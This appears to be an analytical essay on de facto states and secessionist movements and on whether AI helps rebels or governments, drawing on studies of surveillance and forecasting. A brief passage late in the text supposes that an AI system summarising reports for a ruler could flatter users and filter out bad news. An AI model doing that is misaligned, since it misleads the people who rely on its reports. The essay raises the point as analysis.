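Florea's 2014 article *De Facto States in International Politics* counted 34 de facto states between 1945 and 2011. De facto states vary widely in the institutions they build. Florea's later study, which runs to 2016, covers institutions ranging from armies, courts and legislatures to hospitals, schools, banks and social security. Somaliland has a central bank that issues its own currency. Tamil Eelam, which the LTTE ran in Sri Lanka, had district and appeal courts, but the LTTE provided no health care or schooling. In Luhansk, which broke away from Ukraine in 2014, the parliament met irregularly and the new local courts had no civil code.

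AI could have drafted a civil code for Luhansk within hours. But former rebel commanders were fighting each other for control of the government, and whichever of them was winning would have had reason to resist a code that bound him.

Florea's data suggest that security and income help de facto states build institutions. Those with peacekeepers on their territory had more institutions of every kind, probably because peacekeepers kept the home state's army away. Those with assets that are hard to move also had more institutions of every kind. De facto states with foreign military support had more political institutions, such as courts and legislatures, but did not clearly have more taxation or public services. Movements that had split into factions were less likely to tax regularly. None of these factors measures the supply of trained staff, so a shortage of clerks may matter too. But a movement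 could presumably hire clerks more easily once it was safe from attack and had something to tax.

De facto states end in several ways. Eritrea won recognition in 1993, after its forces defeated Ethiopia's army and the new Ethiopian government accepted a referendum. Nigeria retook Biafra by force in 1970, and Sri Lanka's army destroyed Tamil Eelam in 2009. Gagauzia rejoined Moldova peacefully in the mid-1990s in exchange for autonomy. Others, such as Northern Cyprus, have lasted for decades without a settlement.

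Good institutions don't protect a separatist region from a stronger army. Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region of Azerbaijan, had built a working state under Armenia's protection. In September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked, and the region's leaders surrendered within about a day. More than 100,000 people, almost the entire population, fled to Armenia within days.

Dependence on a patron can be just as dangerous in peacetime. Transnistria has one of the more complete governments among de facto states, but it relied on Russian gas that it didn't pay for. When the gas stopped on 1 January 2025, homes lost heating and hot water, and nearly all industry shut down. AI could not have replaced the gas, though it could have helped officials ration electricity and decide which hospitals to supply first.

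Cheap administration could still be valuable to a de facto state that has a patron and is reasonably safe. Such places are often small, many of their educated young people leave, and international lenders won't pay for advisers. An AI system could fill some of those gaps for a long time. AI is therefore more likely to help existing de facto states govern better and last longer than to help more of them win recognition. This could reduce the pressure on both sides to settle, because life without recognition would be easier to bear.

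### Alberta

Alberta's separatists were organised enough to collect 222,597 verified signatures for an independence petition, 25% more than they needed (Colonescu, *Independence could cost Albertans more than it saves*, 2026). But by August a court had invalidated the petition's approval, and an appeal was pending. The provincial government separately put its own question to voters on 19 October.

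That question asked whether Alberta should stay in Canada or begin the legal process towards a second, binding referendum, not whether it should leave (Elections Alberta, *Unofficial Results*, 2026). *Final numbers in* (Farrell, 2026) reports that turnout was 70.4%, the highest for a provincewide vote since at least 1975, and that three-quarters of voters chose to stay.

The first obstacle was that most Albertans didn't want to leave Canada, although support for separation had grown quickly. In ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026), former premier Jason Kenney said separatist parties used to get only 1% or 2% of the vote. He thought anger over COVID-19 restrictions had mobilised many of the activists. Cheaper government had nothing to do with this growth, but voters who fear the cost of a new state might be easier to win over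 if that cost were lower.

After a majority vote to leave, Alberta would still have had to negotiate with Canada. Canada's Supreme Court has ruled that a referendum majority creates a duty to negotiate but not a right to leave. Lawful secession needs a constitutional amendment, along with talks on borders, debts, and Indigenous and minority rights (Colonescu, 2026). Trade would need further agreements. The North American trade pact has no provision for new entrants, so Canada, the United States and Mexico would all have to agree to admit Alberta (C.D. Howe Institute, *An Independent Alberta Would Face a Long and Winding Trade Road*).

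Administration is a real but secondary obstacle to Alberta becoming a recognised state. The province already runs schools, hospitals and courts, so it would mainly have to take on the federal government's functions. AI could make a pension office or passport service cheaper to set up. It might also help Alberta's negotiators, but federal negotiators would have it too.

### Southern Yemen

The Southern Transitional Council (STC) wanted to restore South Yemen, which had been a separate state until 1990. It had fighters, a strong base around the port of Aden and support from the United Arab Emirates. In December 2025 its forces took most of Hadramawt and al-Mahra, two large eastern provinces, which gave it control of nearly all of the former South. On 2 January 2026 its leader, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, announced a two-year transition that would lead to a referendum on independence.

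Saudi Arabia borders both provinces and saw the advance as a threat to its security. It bombed STC forces and backed a counter-offensive by troops loyal to Yemen's recognised government, while the Emirates withdrew their remaining soldiers. The STC lost the eastern provinces and then Aden within days. On 9 January a group of its officials in Riyadh, the Saudi capital, announced that the council was dissolving itself. Members outside Saudi Arabia rejected the announcement and said their colleagues had acted under pressure.

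The STC had also governed badly in some respects. Aden had long power cuts and public employees often went unpaid, so the council lost support there. AI might have helped it keep better payrolls, though much of the problem was a lack of fuel and money. The council lost its territory because a much stronger neighbour opposed it and its patron left, and better records would not have prevented the air strikes it faced.

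### Somaliland

Somaliland has governed itself since 1991, but no UN member recognised it until Israel did in December 2025. The Rio Times' *Somaliland Explained 2026* (2026) links the territory's prospects to its port at Berbera, on the Gulf of Aden, and to the position of the United States. In August 2026 Somaliland still lacked broad recognition and was asking Cyprus and Greece to reconsider their refusal, according to allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026).

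The arguments on both sides are mostly about strategy. American supporters of recognition want partners against Iran and the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that has attacked ships in the Red Sea. In October President Donald Trump called Somaliland "a totally different country" from Somalia. Nine days later China and Djibouti jointly rejected recognition and objected to Somaliland's cooperation with Taiwan (Saxafi Media, 2026, *Trump’s Somaliland Remarks Meet China–Djibouti Pushback*). This looks much like Coggins's account of great powers following their own interests. Somalia also refuses to give up the territory, and many African governments fear that recognition would encourage separatists in their own countries.

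Somaliland's weakest point at home is in the east, where some clans prefer ties with Somalia's capital, Mogadishu. *Why the US should not recognize Somaliland* (Hoehne, 2026) includes the author's photographs of damage from the 2023 fighting between Somaliland's forces and local militias in the town of Lasanod, which Somaliland lost that August. The loss weakens Somaliland's claim to control the territory inside its declared borders, and issuing land titles faster is unlikely to win over easterners who reject its government.

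AI could still help Somaliland, whose government has a small budget and, without recognition, little access to international loans. Better customs records at Berbera might bring in revenue and reassure foreign investors, who would then have their own reasons to lobby for recognition. But Somaliland has been better run than the rest of Somalia for decades, and it won its first recognition only when Israel's calculations changed.

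### Bougainville

Administration matters more in Bougainville, a group of islands in Papua New Guinea with roughly 300,000 people. A civil war over the huge Panguna copper mine, and then over independence, killed thousands between 1988 and 1998. The 2001 peace agreement promised a referendum, and in 2019 almost 98% of voters chose independence. Bougainville's leaders have set 1 September 2027 as the independence date.

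The Alesina–Spolaore model suggests why a place as small as Bougainville would benefit most from cheaper government. Suppose an independent state has fixed costs of $100 million a year. That is about $333 a person in Bougainville, which has about 300,000 people, and $20 a person in Alberta, which has about five million. If AI reduces the fixed costs by 10%, each Bougainvillean saves about $33 a year and each Albertan saves $2.

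Bougainville also lacks administrative capacity. Its autonomous government raises only a small part of its own budget and has been slow to take over powers that the peace agreement already allows it, partly because it is short of trained staff and money. An AI system could draft regulations, prepare budgets and help a few accountants do the work of many. It could also help officials study contracts for reopening the Panguna mine, which closed in 1989 and is the most obvious source of revenue for a new state. Landowners would still have to agree to the reopening, and an investor would have to risk billions of dollars on it.

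Even so, the home state keeps its veto. The referendum was not binding, and the peace agreement leaves the final decision to Papua New Guinea's parliament, which had not ratified the result by mid-2025. Some hesitant national politicians doubt that Bougainville could fund itself, and a more capable administration might persuade them. Others fear that if Bougainville leaves, provinces with gas fields and gold mines will ask to leave too, and they might worry more about this if Bougainville governed itself well.

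## What governments gain from the same technology

Papua New Guinea's government can use AI as easily as Bougainville's can, and most governments facing rebellion or secession are in a similar position. If a rebel group and the government it fights both double their capacity to govern, the rebels may be no closer to ruling.

Economists often describe such rivalries with a contest formula:

p = R/(R + S)

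R is the rebels' capacity, S is the state's, and p is the probability that the rebels end up governing a disputed area. The table starts from R = 1 and S = 4.

| Gain from AI | R | S | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 50% for both sides | 1.5 | 6.0 | 20% |
| 50% for the rebels, 10% for the state | 1.5 | 4.4 | 25% |
| 10% for the rebels, 50% for the state | 1.1 | 6.0 | 15% |

Only relative gains matter, and they matter most when the two sides are evenly matched. If the rebels become 10% stronger and the state gains nothing, the rebels' probability of winning, p, rises from 50% to 52.4% in an even contest, but only from 2% to 2.2% where the state starts out 49 times as strong.

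The formula represents capacity as a single number, S, but how much a government gains from AI depends on which of its problems AI eases. A police database, for example, adds nothing to S in a valley that the police can't enter.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence concerns surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires, and that authoritarian states are not the only ones to use it. If, hypothetically, a million people each wrote 20 short messages a day and a human reader needed ten seconds for each, reading them all would take nearly 7,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 tokens a message and the Anthropic prices given earlier, a model could read them for about $3,200 a day.

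In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, its police bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

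This makes the effect of AI hard to measure, because police buy it where they already have trouble. Beraja and colleagues got round the problem with the weather, which affects whether people protest but which officials can't control. They used 18 weather measures, together with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, to predict local unrest. Then they estimated

U = b₁A + b₂W + b₃(W × A) + controls

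where U is unrest, A is the AI that police had already bought and W is how far the weather favoured unrest. If AI works, b₃ should be negative, meaning that the same weather leads to less unrest where police have more AI.

Protest-friendly weather increased unrest less where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, one standard deviation more of such weather added 0.92 standard deviations of unrest. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, it added 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half, but cameras alone had no clear effect. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later and put more of their new hires in desk jobs.

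The basic estimate is only weakly significant, and prefectures with a lot of police AI may differ from others in ways the study did not account for. However, AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects well-run local governments that readily adopt new technology. The study's main limitation as evidence about civil wars is that it covers protest. Cameras can identify demonstrators in a city square, but guerrillas usually avoid places with cameras.

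Even so, protest in China has kept rising, as Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. They argue that surveillance makes organising riskier but doesn't resolve grievances such as unpaid wages and seized land. Both findings can be true, because AI may prevent some protests while new grievances cause others. Carrozza and colleagues also stress that China's control depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which it built up long before it had facial recognition.

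AI could be more useful against separatists than against other opponents, because separatists often speak a minority language. Governments used to need loyal speakers of that language to follow separatists' conversations. China now uses language models to monitor communication in Tibetan, Uyghur, Korean and Mongolian, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Politics of AI Surveillance*.

### Finding opponents without holding the village

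In Kalyvas's account of civil war, an army needs control of a village before residents will tell it who the rebels are. Online surveillance offers a way around this, because a government can read messages sent from a village where it has no soldiers.

The main evidence comes from Syria. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) compared internet access with killings by Bashar al-Assad's government in different parts of the country. She argues that leaving the internet on helped the government find particular people, especially in areas it didn't fully control. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gohdes (2014) estimated that about one in four killings was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none. A CPH Tech Policy Brief on her later book adds that online surveillance mattered less where the government had its own people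 on the ground. This suggests that surveillance partly replaced local informers, who take years to recruit and may lie.

The government chose when to cut the internet, and often did so as part of an offensive, so the difference doesn't show that restoring access would have made the bombing more selective. The data also end in 2015, before modern AI. At that time, police sometimes detained people just to get their Facebook passwords. AI could now sort far more messages than Assad's analysts could read.

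An AI system could also pick out the wrong people. Suppose 1,000 of a region's million residents help the rebels, and the system classifies 99% of both helpers and non-helpers correctly. It flags 990 helpers and 9,990 innocent people, so only about 9% of those it flags are helpers. Investigators could use this as a list of leads, but a hard-pressed army might arrest everyone on it. That would drive people towards the rebels, as indiscriminate punishment often does.

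Myanmar's army has expanded its surveillance while fighting a war across much of the country. Its AI cameras work with identity records and biometric data, according to ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026). The army detained more than 20,000 people for online content between 2024 and May 2026, by its own figures. Human Rights Myanmar says a global network of foreign companies supplied the equipment, so the army didn't have to develop it. But cameras need power, network connections and police who can reach the area, so they are likely to help the army most in cities it already holds. They can make it harder for the opposition to run an underground school in Yangon, though they don't give the army control of a district it has lost.

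### Better services in neglected regions

A government can also use AI to remove some of the reasons people turn to rebels, such as being unable to get a fair hearing in state courts. A distant ministry could answer applications in local languages, clear a backlog of land cases and raise more tax from towns it had barely taxed, as Madina did with its tablets.

AI can also help officials decide who should receive aid. In 2020 Togo's government used machine learning and mobile phone records to choose poor people for emergency cash payments. A government could use the same approach to find villages whose clinics have run out of drugs. The approach would miss people without phones, who may be the poorest.

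The data that help a ministry find hungry families can also help the police find dissidents. People who expect this may avoid registering for aid, so a government that wants the loyalty of a rebellious region has some reason to keep the two uses separate. However, the security services will often want the data.

### Moving local knowledge to the capital

Better information could also change where governments make decisions. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather all the knowledge scattered among people on the spot. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and it lets the headquarters process much more of that data at once.

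Their model has a headquarters and N local managers. Central direction makes a manager's effort λ times as productive, because the headquarters can fit it together with what the others are doing. A manager working alone achieves only a share α of what the same effort would achieve with the headquarters' help. The headquarters can keep track of K managers' operations. If local knowledge can't move, it is better to leave control with the managers. If it can, central control is more efficient whenever

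λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

Suppose a capital oversees 20 districts, α is 0.2, and coordination makes local work 1.5 times as productive (λ = 1.5). If the capital can keep track of 5 districts, λ would have to exceed 4.9, so under the formula it has no reason to take over. If AI lets it keep track of all 20, λ needs to exceed only 1.22, and central control is more efficient. Central control becomes the more efficient option once the capital can keep track of 17 districts.

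Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from firms. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart's head office used sales data from every store to decide what each would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. These trends fit the theory, but they began long before today's AI and have other possible causes.

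Governments have also centralised in response to new technology. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which covers the United States between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines spread, politicians could check on distant officials more easily, and the federal bureaucracy grew.

If AI has a similar effect, it could reduce the advantage in local knowledge that rebels and regional leaders often have over the capital. A president may tolerate a provincial strongman because only he knows which elders can stop a feud. If the president's staff could learn this from court files and phone records, the president might see less need to share power with the strongman.

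But unlike a shop manager reporting how many cookies she sold, a villager has good reason to hide who is sleeping in his barn, so the most useful knowledge in a civil war may never reach a database. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect people to keep an advantage over AI in rare situations with little data, which would include many local conflicts.

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, knowledge can also move from headquarters to local managers, which can make decentralisation practical where it wasn't before. This could be the more important effect for a separatist region, because AI can supply much of the legal and technical knowledge the region once needed from the capital. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think central control would still have the advantage where parts of an organisation depend heavily on one another. This is more likely to apply to a shared power grid or river than to village schools.

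More efficient central control could also increase support for secession. If the central government uses AI to overrule local councils more often, residents may resent its decisions even when they are technically better.

Rulers may also learn less than they think. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that whoever selects and summarises information for a ruler can gain power over the ruler's decisions. According to a Chinese chronicle, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented the emperor with a deer, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. An AI system that ranks and drafts reports could create a milder version of this problem, especially if it tends to tell users what they want to hear. The system, or the officials who supply its information, might filter out bad news, so that a president reads that a province is calm when it is not.

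Niu also found fewer publicly recorded AI failures in countries with more capable and more digital governments. These governments may hide failures or may have fewer of them, and the sample is small.

### Unequal access to data, computers and networks

Even if both sides can use AI, governments usually have more of what it needs:

| Resource | Government | Rebel group |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Identity records, tax files, phone records, camera feeds | What members and residents tell it, and files it captures |
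| Power and computers | A national grid and data centres | Generators, solar panels and laptops, unless it holds a city |
| The strongest models | Usually a legal contract | Accounts that developers can close |
| Phone and internet networks | Can order companies to monitor or cut them | Mostly depends on networks it doesn't control |
| Rules on buying and using AI | Tenders, audits and often privacy law | Few or none |

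Governments do not always have better access to AI than the groups that oppose them. Peaceful separatists in Alberta can buy the same AI subscriptions as the Canadian government, and sanctions restrict what some governments can buy.

Rebels have the advantage in the last row. Boko Haram's factions could set up AI units without holding a tender, while US agencies must have chief AI officers, publish inventories of how they use AI and follow minimum risk practices for important uses. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that procedures accumulated over several eras help explain why government technology stagnates. Yet American agencies had reported more than 3,600 uses of AI by spring 2026, so the rules had not prevented adoption. The rules may also catch some mistakes that a rebel group would discover only after it had punished the wrong person.

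Account bans can disrupt a unit that relies on a few subscriptions, but not a group that has already downloaded an open-weight model. Developers also ban people who appear to work for governments. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users had also asked it to analyse announcements of Uyghur rights protests and to draft promotional material that described sending reports to Chinese embassies. But weaker models can also do the ordinary tasks behind these tools, such as classifying text and mapping who talks to whom. A ban may cause a government with its own programmers more delay than lasting harm.

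Chip controls probably constrain governments more than rebels. Analysing thousands of camera feeds takes a lot of computing power, while a rebel clerk with a small model needs only a laptop. According to The Insider, authoritarian governments need powerful chips for their surveillance systems and sometimes get them through legal exceptions, but more often through grey-market suppliers or domestic production. Controls can make surveillance more expensive and limit its scale without ending it. They don't remove chips that a government already owns or stop it from buying a finished system from abroad.

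An internet shutdown affects rebels more immediately, cutting them off from online payments and from AI models on developers' servers, and making it harder for scattered units to coordinate. Many governments can impose one because only a few companies connect their country to the outside world. Syria had a single main provider in 2011 and had gone through seven nationwide shutdowns by 2014. Ethiopia cut off the Tigray region for more than two years, according to *Repression in the Digital Age*, a post on the blog abuaardvark. According to the same post, Starlink satellite terminals reduced the effect of Russian disruption in Ukraine.

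An internet shutdown doesn't stop a model that runs offline, so a rebel judge could still use one to draft a ruling. The government also loses messages it could have read, and it loses tips if it cuts phone service too. Gohdes expects governments to prefer short shutdowns because going without this information for long could endanger them. Civilians lose contact with their families and can't find out which roads are safe. A government that cuts a region off for months also halts its own online services there, which it may have hoped would win people back.

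### When weak states buy AI

An advantage in data and computing may not help a government that can't use it. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on assessments of AI systems in poorer countries, calls state capacity the hardest constraint. Several of these systems arrived with no plan for the staff, data or budgets they needed. A model that predicts landslides, for example, saves lives only if officials can warn villagers and rescue them.

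The United Nations Development Programme, which has worked on AI in more than 50 countries, similarly warns in *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) that governments are adopting AI faster than they are building institutions that can hold its users to account. Poor infrastructure, tight budgets and weak bargaining power with technology companies help explain this in developing countries.

Lack of training can be an obstacle even in a middle-income capital. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes two agencies in Brazil's Federal District that used free versions of commercial AI systems because they had no budget for paid ones. Generic AI courses hadn't solved the problem, but productivity rose after staff learned a structured method for using the systems on their own work. The measurements for the health department's internal control office compare one year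 with the next, so other changes could have contributed. The author also teaches AI at the district's school of government, and so has a stake in the value of training. Still, the case suggests that a government can make cheap improvements if it has competent staff to train, which a ministry with empty posts in a rebellious province lacks.

Governments differ widely in how much AI surveillance they can buy. At least 11 African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on AI-enabled city surveillance, according to research summarised in African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*. Nigeria spent over $470 million, or roughly $2 per person, and Mauritius spent $456 million, or more than $350 per person. Mauritius has no insurgency, while Nigeria has several armed groups, many in rural areas that city cameras don't cover.

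Carrozza and colleagues, however, expect AI to help governments that are becoming more authoritarian more than those that already have firm control. They reason that China took decades to build its system of control, but a weak state can now buy cameras, software and a command centre as a package. China's exports of these systems may also get cheaper and better. Beraja and colleagues found that firms with contracts from police in restive prefectures produced 49% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting.

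The two views are partly about different tasks. A foreign company can install cameras around a presidential palace in a few months, but it can't supply honest judges for a border province. A weak government might therefore become better at surviving in its capital without becoming better at governing the rest of the country. It could lose interest in distant regions if it no longer feared that unrest there would spread to the capital.

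Shapiro and Siegel's model of tips and intercepts gives another reason to expect a widening gap. If AI supplied an extra 0.4 of the available information, the capable army in the earlier example would be 36 percentage points more likely to control an area, but the weak one only 4 points more likely.

### Which states face more risk

The table below uses the contest formula to combine these arguments. The rebels' capacity starts at 1, and AI raises it by 30% in every case. The governments' gains are guesses based on the argument that strong states make better use of AI.

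| State | S before AI | State's gain | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 49 | 50% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Middling | 4 | 20% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Weak | 1 | 5% | 50.0% | 55.3% |

If Carrozza and colleagues are right and the weak state gains 40% from imported systems, its p falls to 48.1% instead. The result for weak states therefore depends on whether they gain more than their opponents' 30%. They may do so in urban surveillance, but probably not in running courts and clinics in contested districts, because the rebels are already there and the government's officials often aren't.

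The states most at risk are therefore likely to be those where an armed group already has fighters and territory but lacks administrators, and where the government can buy technology but can't get officials to use it. A strong state with a peaceful separatist movement has to persuade people to stay. Better surveillance wouldn't have helped Canada do that in Alberta, and might have pushed some Albertans towards leaving.

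Somalia comes closer to the dangerous case. With revenue as the measure of capacity, al-Shabaab's $100 million and the federal government's $250 million give p = 29%. This measure is crude because foreign troops and aid also support the government, and clan militias fight on several sides. Al-Shabaab already has tax collectors and courts, so it may have less to gain from AI than a newer group with equally strong forces. Losing foreign support would probably hurt the government more than any advantage al-Shabaab could get from better software.

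## Forecasts that states will break up

An estimate of a few extra percentage points of risk in weak states is modest compared with some published forecasts, in which AI changes borders across much of the world by the mid-2040s.

### Cheaper bargaining and cheaper drones

Samuel Hammond made the most detailed of these forecasts in a 2023 series for the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he is now chief economist. He starts from Coase's explanation of why firms exist, which is that companies employ people directly when outside contractors are hard to find, bargain with and check on. Hammond thinks governments exist partly for the same reason, since taxing or regulating people is easier than bargaining with each of them.

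If AI makes bargaining and monitoring easier, private organisations can provide more services that only governments could organise before. Hammond gives the small-scale example of New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years as passengers switched to ride-hailing apps. He expects private arbitrators, insurers and security firms to similarly draw people away from courts, inspectors and police. At the same time, AI-written lawsuits would overwhelm the courts, and AI accountants would complicate tax returns faster than officials could audit them. Slow governments would then either fragment or shrink to a few core functions.

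Hammond forecasts that tax revenue will fall and regulators will lose track of the economy between 2032 and 2035. After 2040, the forecast has many cities turning themselves into company towns with their own checkpoints, and the US military spending most of its effort on internal threats, including a growing number of sovereignty movements.

Hammond also expects consolidation. In his forecast, countries become police states or Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, or open societies with very capable digital governments, and the strong ones conquer their failed neighbours. He explains in essays for the Foundation for American Innovation that small jurisdictions may not last because they are easy to conquer. They have to merge, sign treaties or build armies, as Europe's principalities did on the way to becoming nation-states. His main historical comparison is the printing press, which contributed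 first to civil wars and later to stronger states. In the opening essay, the alternative to fragmentation is a single worldwide "AI Leviathan" that keeps order through surveillance.

AI has advanced at least as fast as Hammond's timeline requires, but the political steps in it aren't due for several years. They also depend on his assumption that the US government changes little or not at all. US agencies have reported thousands of uses of AI, which counts against that assumption, though an agency can adopt AI without reforming. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a tax department whose fraud-detection system correctly identified fake firms. Officials had no clear process for acting on the results, so they followed up late and inconsistently.

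Much of what Hammond describes would not be state fragmentation. A neighbourhood that hires its own guards and arbitrators is still part of the United States as long as federal law applies there. Bullock and colleagues allow for either a "despotic" state or an "absent" one, so their argument is better read as a forecast of growing differences between countries than of secession.

Stephen Sims, a political scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, bases his argument on force rather than bargaining costs. His 2026 essay for The New Atlantis, *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, begins with two operations in June 2025. Israel launched small drones from inside Iran against Iranian air defences, and Ukraine used drones hidden in cargo trucks to hit bombers deep inside Russia. Governments used to assume that bases and power stations far from the border were fairly safe. If small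 groups can now reach them cheaply, a government may be unable to protect its people, who then have less reason to accept its authority.

Sims expects this to break weak states first, for example in parts of Yemen and Pakistan. The government would survive in name while warlords or companies backed by great powers took over, much as the Hudson's Bay Company once ruled large parts of North America for Britain. States in Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia would instead consolidate. They would register and track everyone inside their borders, replace much of their bureaucracy with AI and come to resemble nineteenth-century nation-states. He compares them to the Catholic Church after the Reformation, which lost much of Europe but became more centralised and professional.

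Sims calls this a thought experiment and accepts that perhaps none of it will happen. His two examples are also weak evidence about rebels, because states carried out both operations. Neither Iran nor Russia lost territory as a result, and Sims says that Ukraine's strike did not change the front line.

In both forecasts, the number of states could fall while governments lose control of more territory. If one neighbour conquered three failed states, for example, there would be three fewer countries. Anyone testing these forecasts therefore has to count lost territory separately from new states.

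### A prediction from 1997

*The Sovereign Individual* (Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1997) predicted that cheap computing would destroy the nation-state. It argued that governments depend on taxing wealth they can reach, and that wealth would move into encrypted transactions they couldn't reach. Skilled people could work from anywhere, so countries would have to compete for them as customers. The book expected governments' capacity to tax to fall by 50 to 70%, small jurisdictions to do better than large ones, and the state to break up. *The march of the sovereign individuals*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, summarises the predicted result as hundreds of overlapping sovereignties.

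They expected all this "within a lifetime", so the deadline has not passed, but 29 years is long enough to see some change. The United Nations had 185 members in 1997 and has 193 now. Five of the eight new members, Kiribati, Nauru, Tonga, Tuvalu and Switzerland, were independent long before they joined. The other three did break away from larger states: Timor-Leste after an occupation, Montenegro in the last stage of Yugoslavia's break-up, and South Sudan after decades of civil war. Cheap computing had little to do with any of these. Tax revenue in the rich countries of the OECD averages about a third of national output, roughly the same as in the late 1990s.

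These forecasts are a useful test because the technology they relied on has arrived. Computing became far cheaper, many people can work from anywhere, and digital money exists. The predicted political consequences didn't follow, probably because most income still passes through employers, banks and shops that a government can find. Computers also made it easier for governments to check the reports these businesses file.

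In his preface to the 2020 edition of Davidson and Rees-Mogg, the investor Peter Thiel says that the rise of China was the main thing they missed. China used information technology to strengthen a large central state. It also crushed Hong Kong, which they had treated as a model of the small jurisdictions that would flourish. Thiel still thinks the trends they identified are at work, but he sees AI as a centralising technology and cryptography as a decentralising one.

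The failure of one forecast doesn't show that the next will fail. Computers in 1997 moved information around, whereas AI agents can do the work of the people who handled it, which is closer to what a would-be government lacks. But the earlier failure does show that a technology can become as cheap as a forecaster expects without weakening states, because governments adapt and much of their power never depended on the cost that fell.

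### What statistical forecasts measure

Statistical forecasters look for conditions that came before past conflicts, rather than starting from a mechanism, and check whether the same conditions predict later conflicts.

The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) studied countries with more than 500,000 people between 1955 and 2003. It counted 141 episodes of instability, including civil wars, genocides, collapses of democracy and secessions outside the law, but left out peacefully negotiated splits such as Czechoslovakia's.

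For 117 of these episodes they had data from two years before the trouble started. They compared each one with three randomly chosen countries from the same region and year that stayed stable. This is how medical researchers study rare diseases, and it keeps the model from merely learning that Africa had more wars than Europe. After testing dozens of possible causes, they kept four:

| Condition two years earlier | Odds of instability |
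|---|---|
| Partial democracy with polarised, winner-take-all politics | 37 times those of a full autocracy |
| Armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries | 22 times those of other countries |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | 6.6 times those at the 25th percentile |
| Government discrimination against a minority | 1.9 times those of other countries |

The figure for neighbours is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 3 to 142.

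Goldstone and colleagues then asked how an analyst with this model would have done from 1995 to 2004, using only the data available before each forecast. Of the 21 episodes that began in those years, 18 were in countries that the model ranked in the riskiest fifth. But there were also 233 false alarms, meaning a country in the riskiest fifth that stayed stable that year. The chance of instability was therefore

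18/(18 + 233) ≈ 7%

in the riskiest fifth and 0.3% elsewhere. The model was right 81% of the time. An analyst who always predicted stability would have been right 98% of the time, though she would have missed every episode. The model's value is in showing which countries to worry about, since even most of those stay stable in any given year.

None of the four inputs measures rebels' organisational costs. The rejected variables include income, foreign aid, corruption, mountains and secondary schooling, which might roughly indicate how many potential clerks a country has. Goldstone and colleagues explain the result by arguing that most countries have people with the grievances and resources to rebel, but that a united and competent government can defeat them, so rebels succeed mainly where the ruling elite is divided. If they are right, AI's effect on a country's ruling factions matters more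 than its effect on rebel book-keeping.

However, the model can't rule out organisational costs as a cause, because nobody had worldwide data on them to test. National schooling is a poor guide to whether a particular group has an accountant. Later models don't measure these costs either. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) uses only the type of government, infant mortality and the number of years since the last episode of instability.

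Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the Task Force model was most accurate for 1995–2004, the years its makers had used to test it, and relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings don't fully explain the decline. Causes of instability seem to change over time, so AI could become one that a model based on past patterns would miss. But because the model lost accuracy before AI agents existed, further errors wouldn't show that AI was responsible.

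The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which forecasts deaths instead of instability. It uses machine learning to predict how many people will die each month in conflicts involving a state, up to three years ahead. Its inputs are past violence, social and economic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions (PRIO, 2025). For 2026 it projected 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, 4,300 in Sudan and 1,700 in Somalia. It correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries for 2024.

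Predicting conflict is easier than it sounds, because wars tend to continue. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier contest to predict changes in deaths, most entries lost to a simple model that always predicted no change. Even sophisticated systems failed to predict new outbreaks in peaceful places. The monthly records show no conflict deaths in 87% of cases for countries and 99% for squares about 55 kilometres wide, so a forecaster who always predicts zero will usually be right but will miss every case in which people die.

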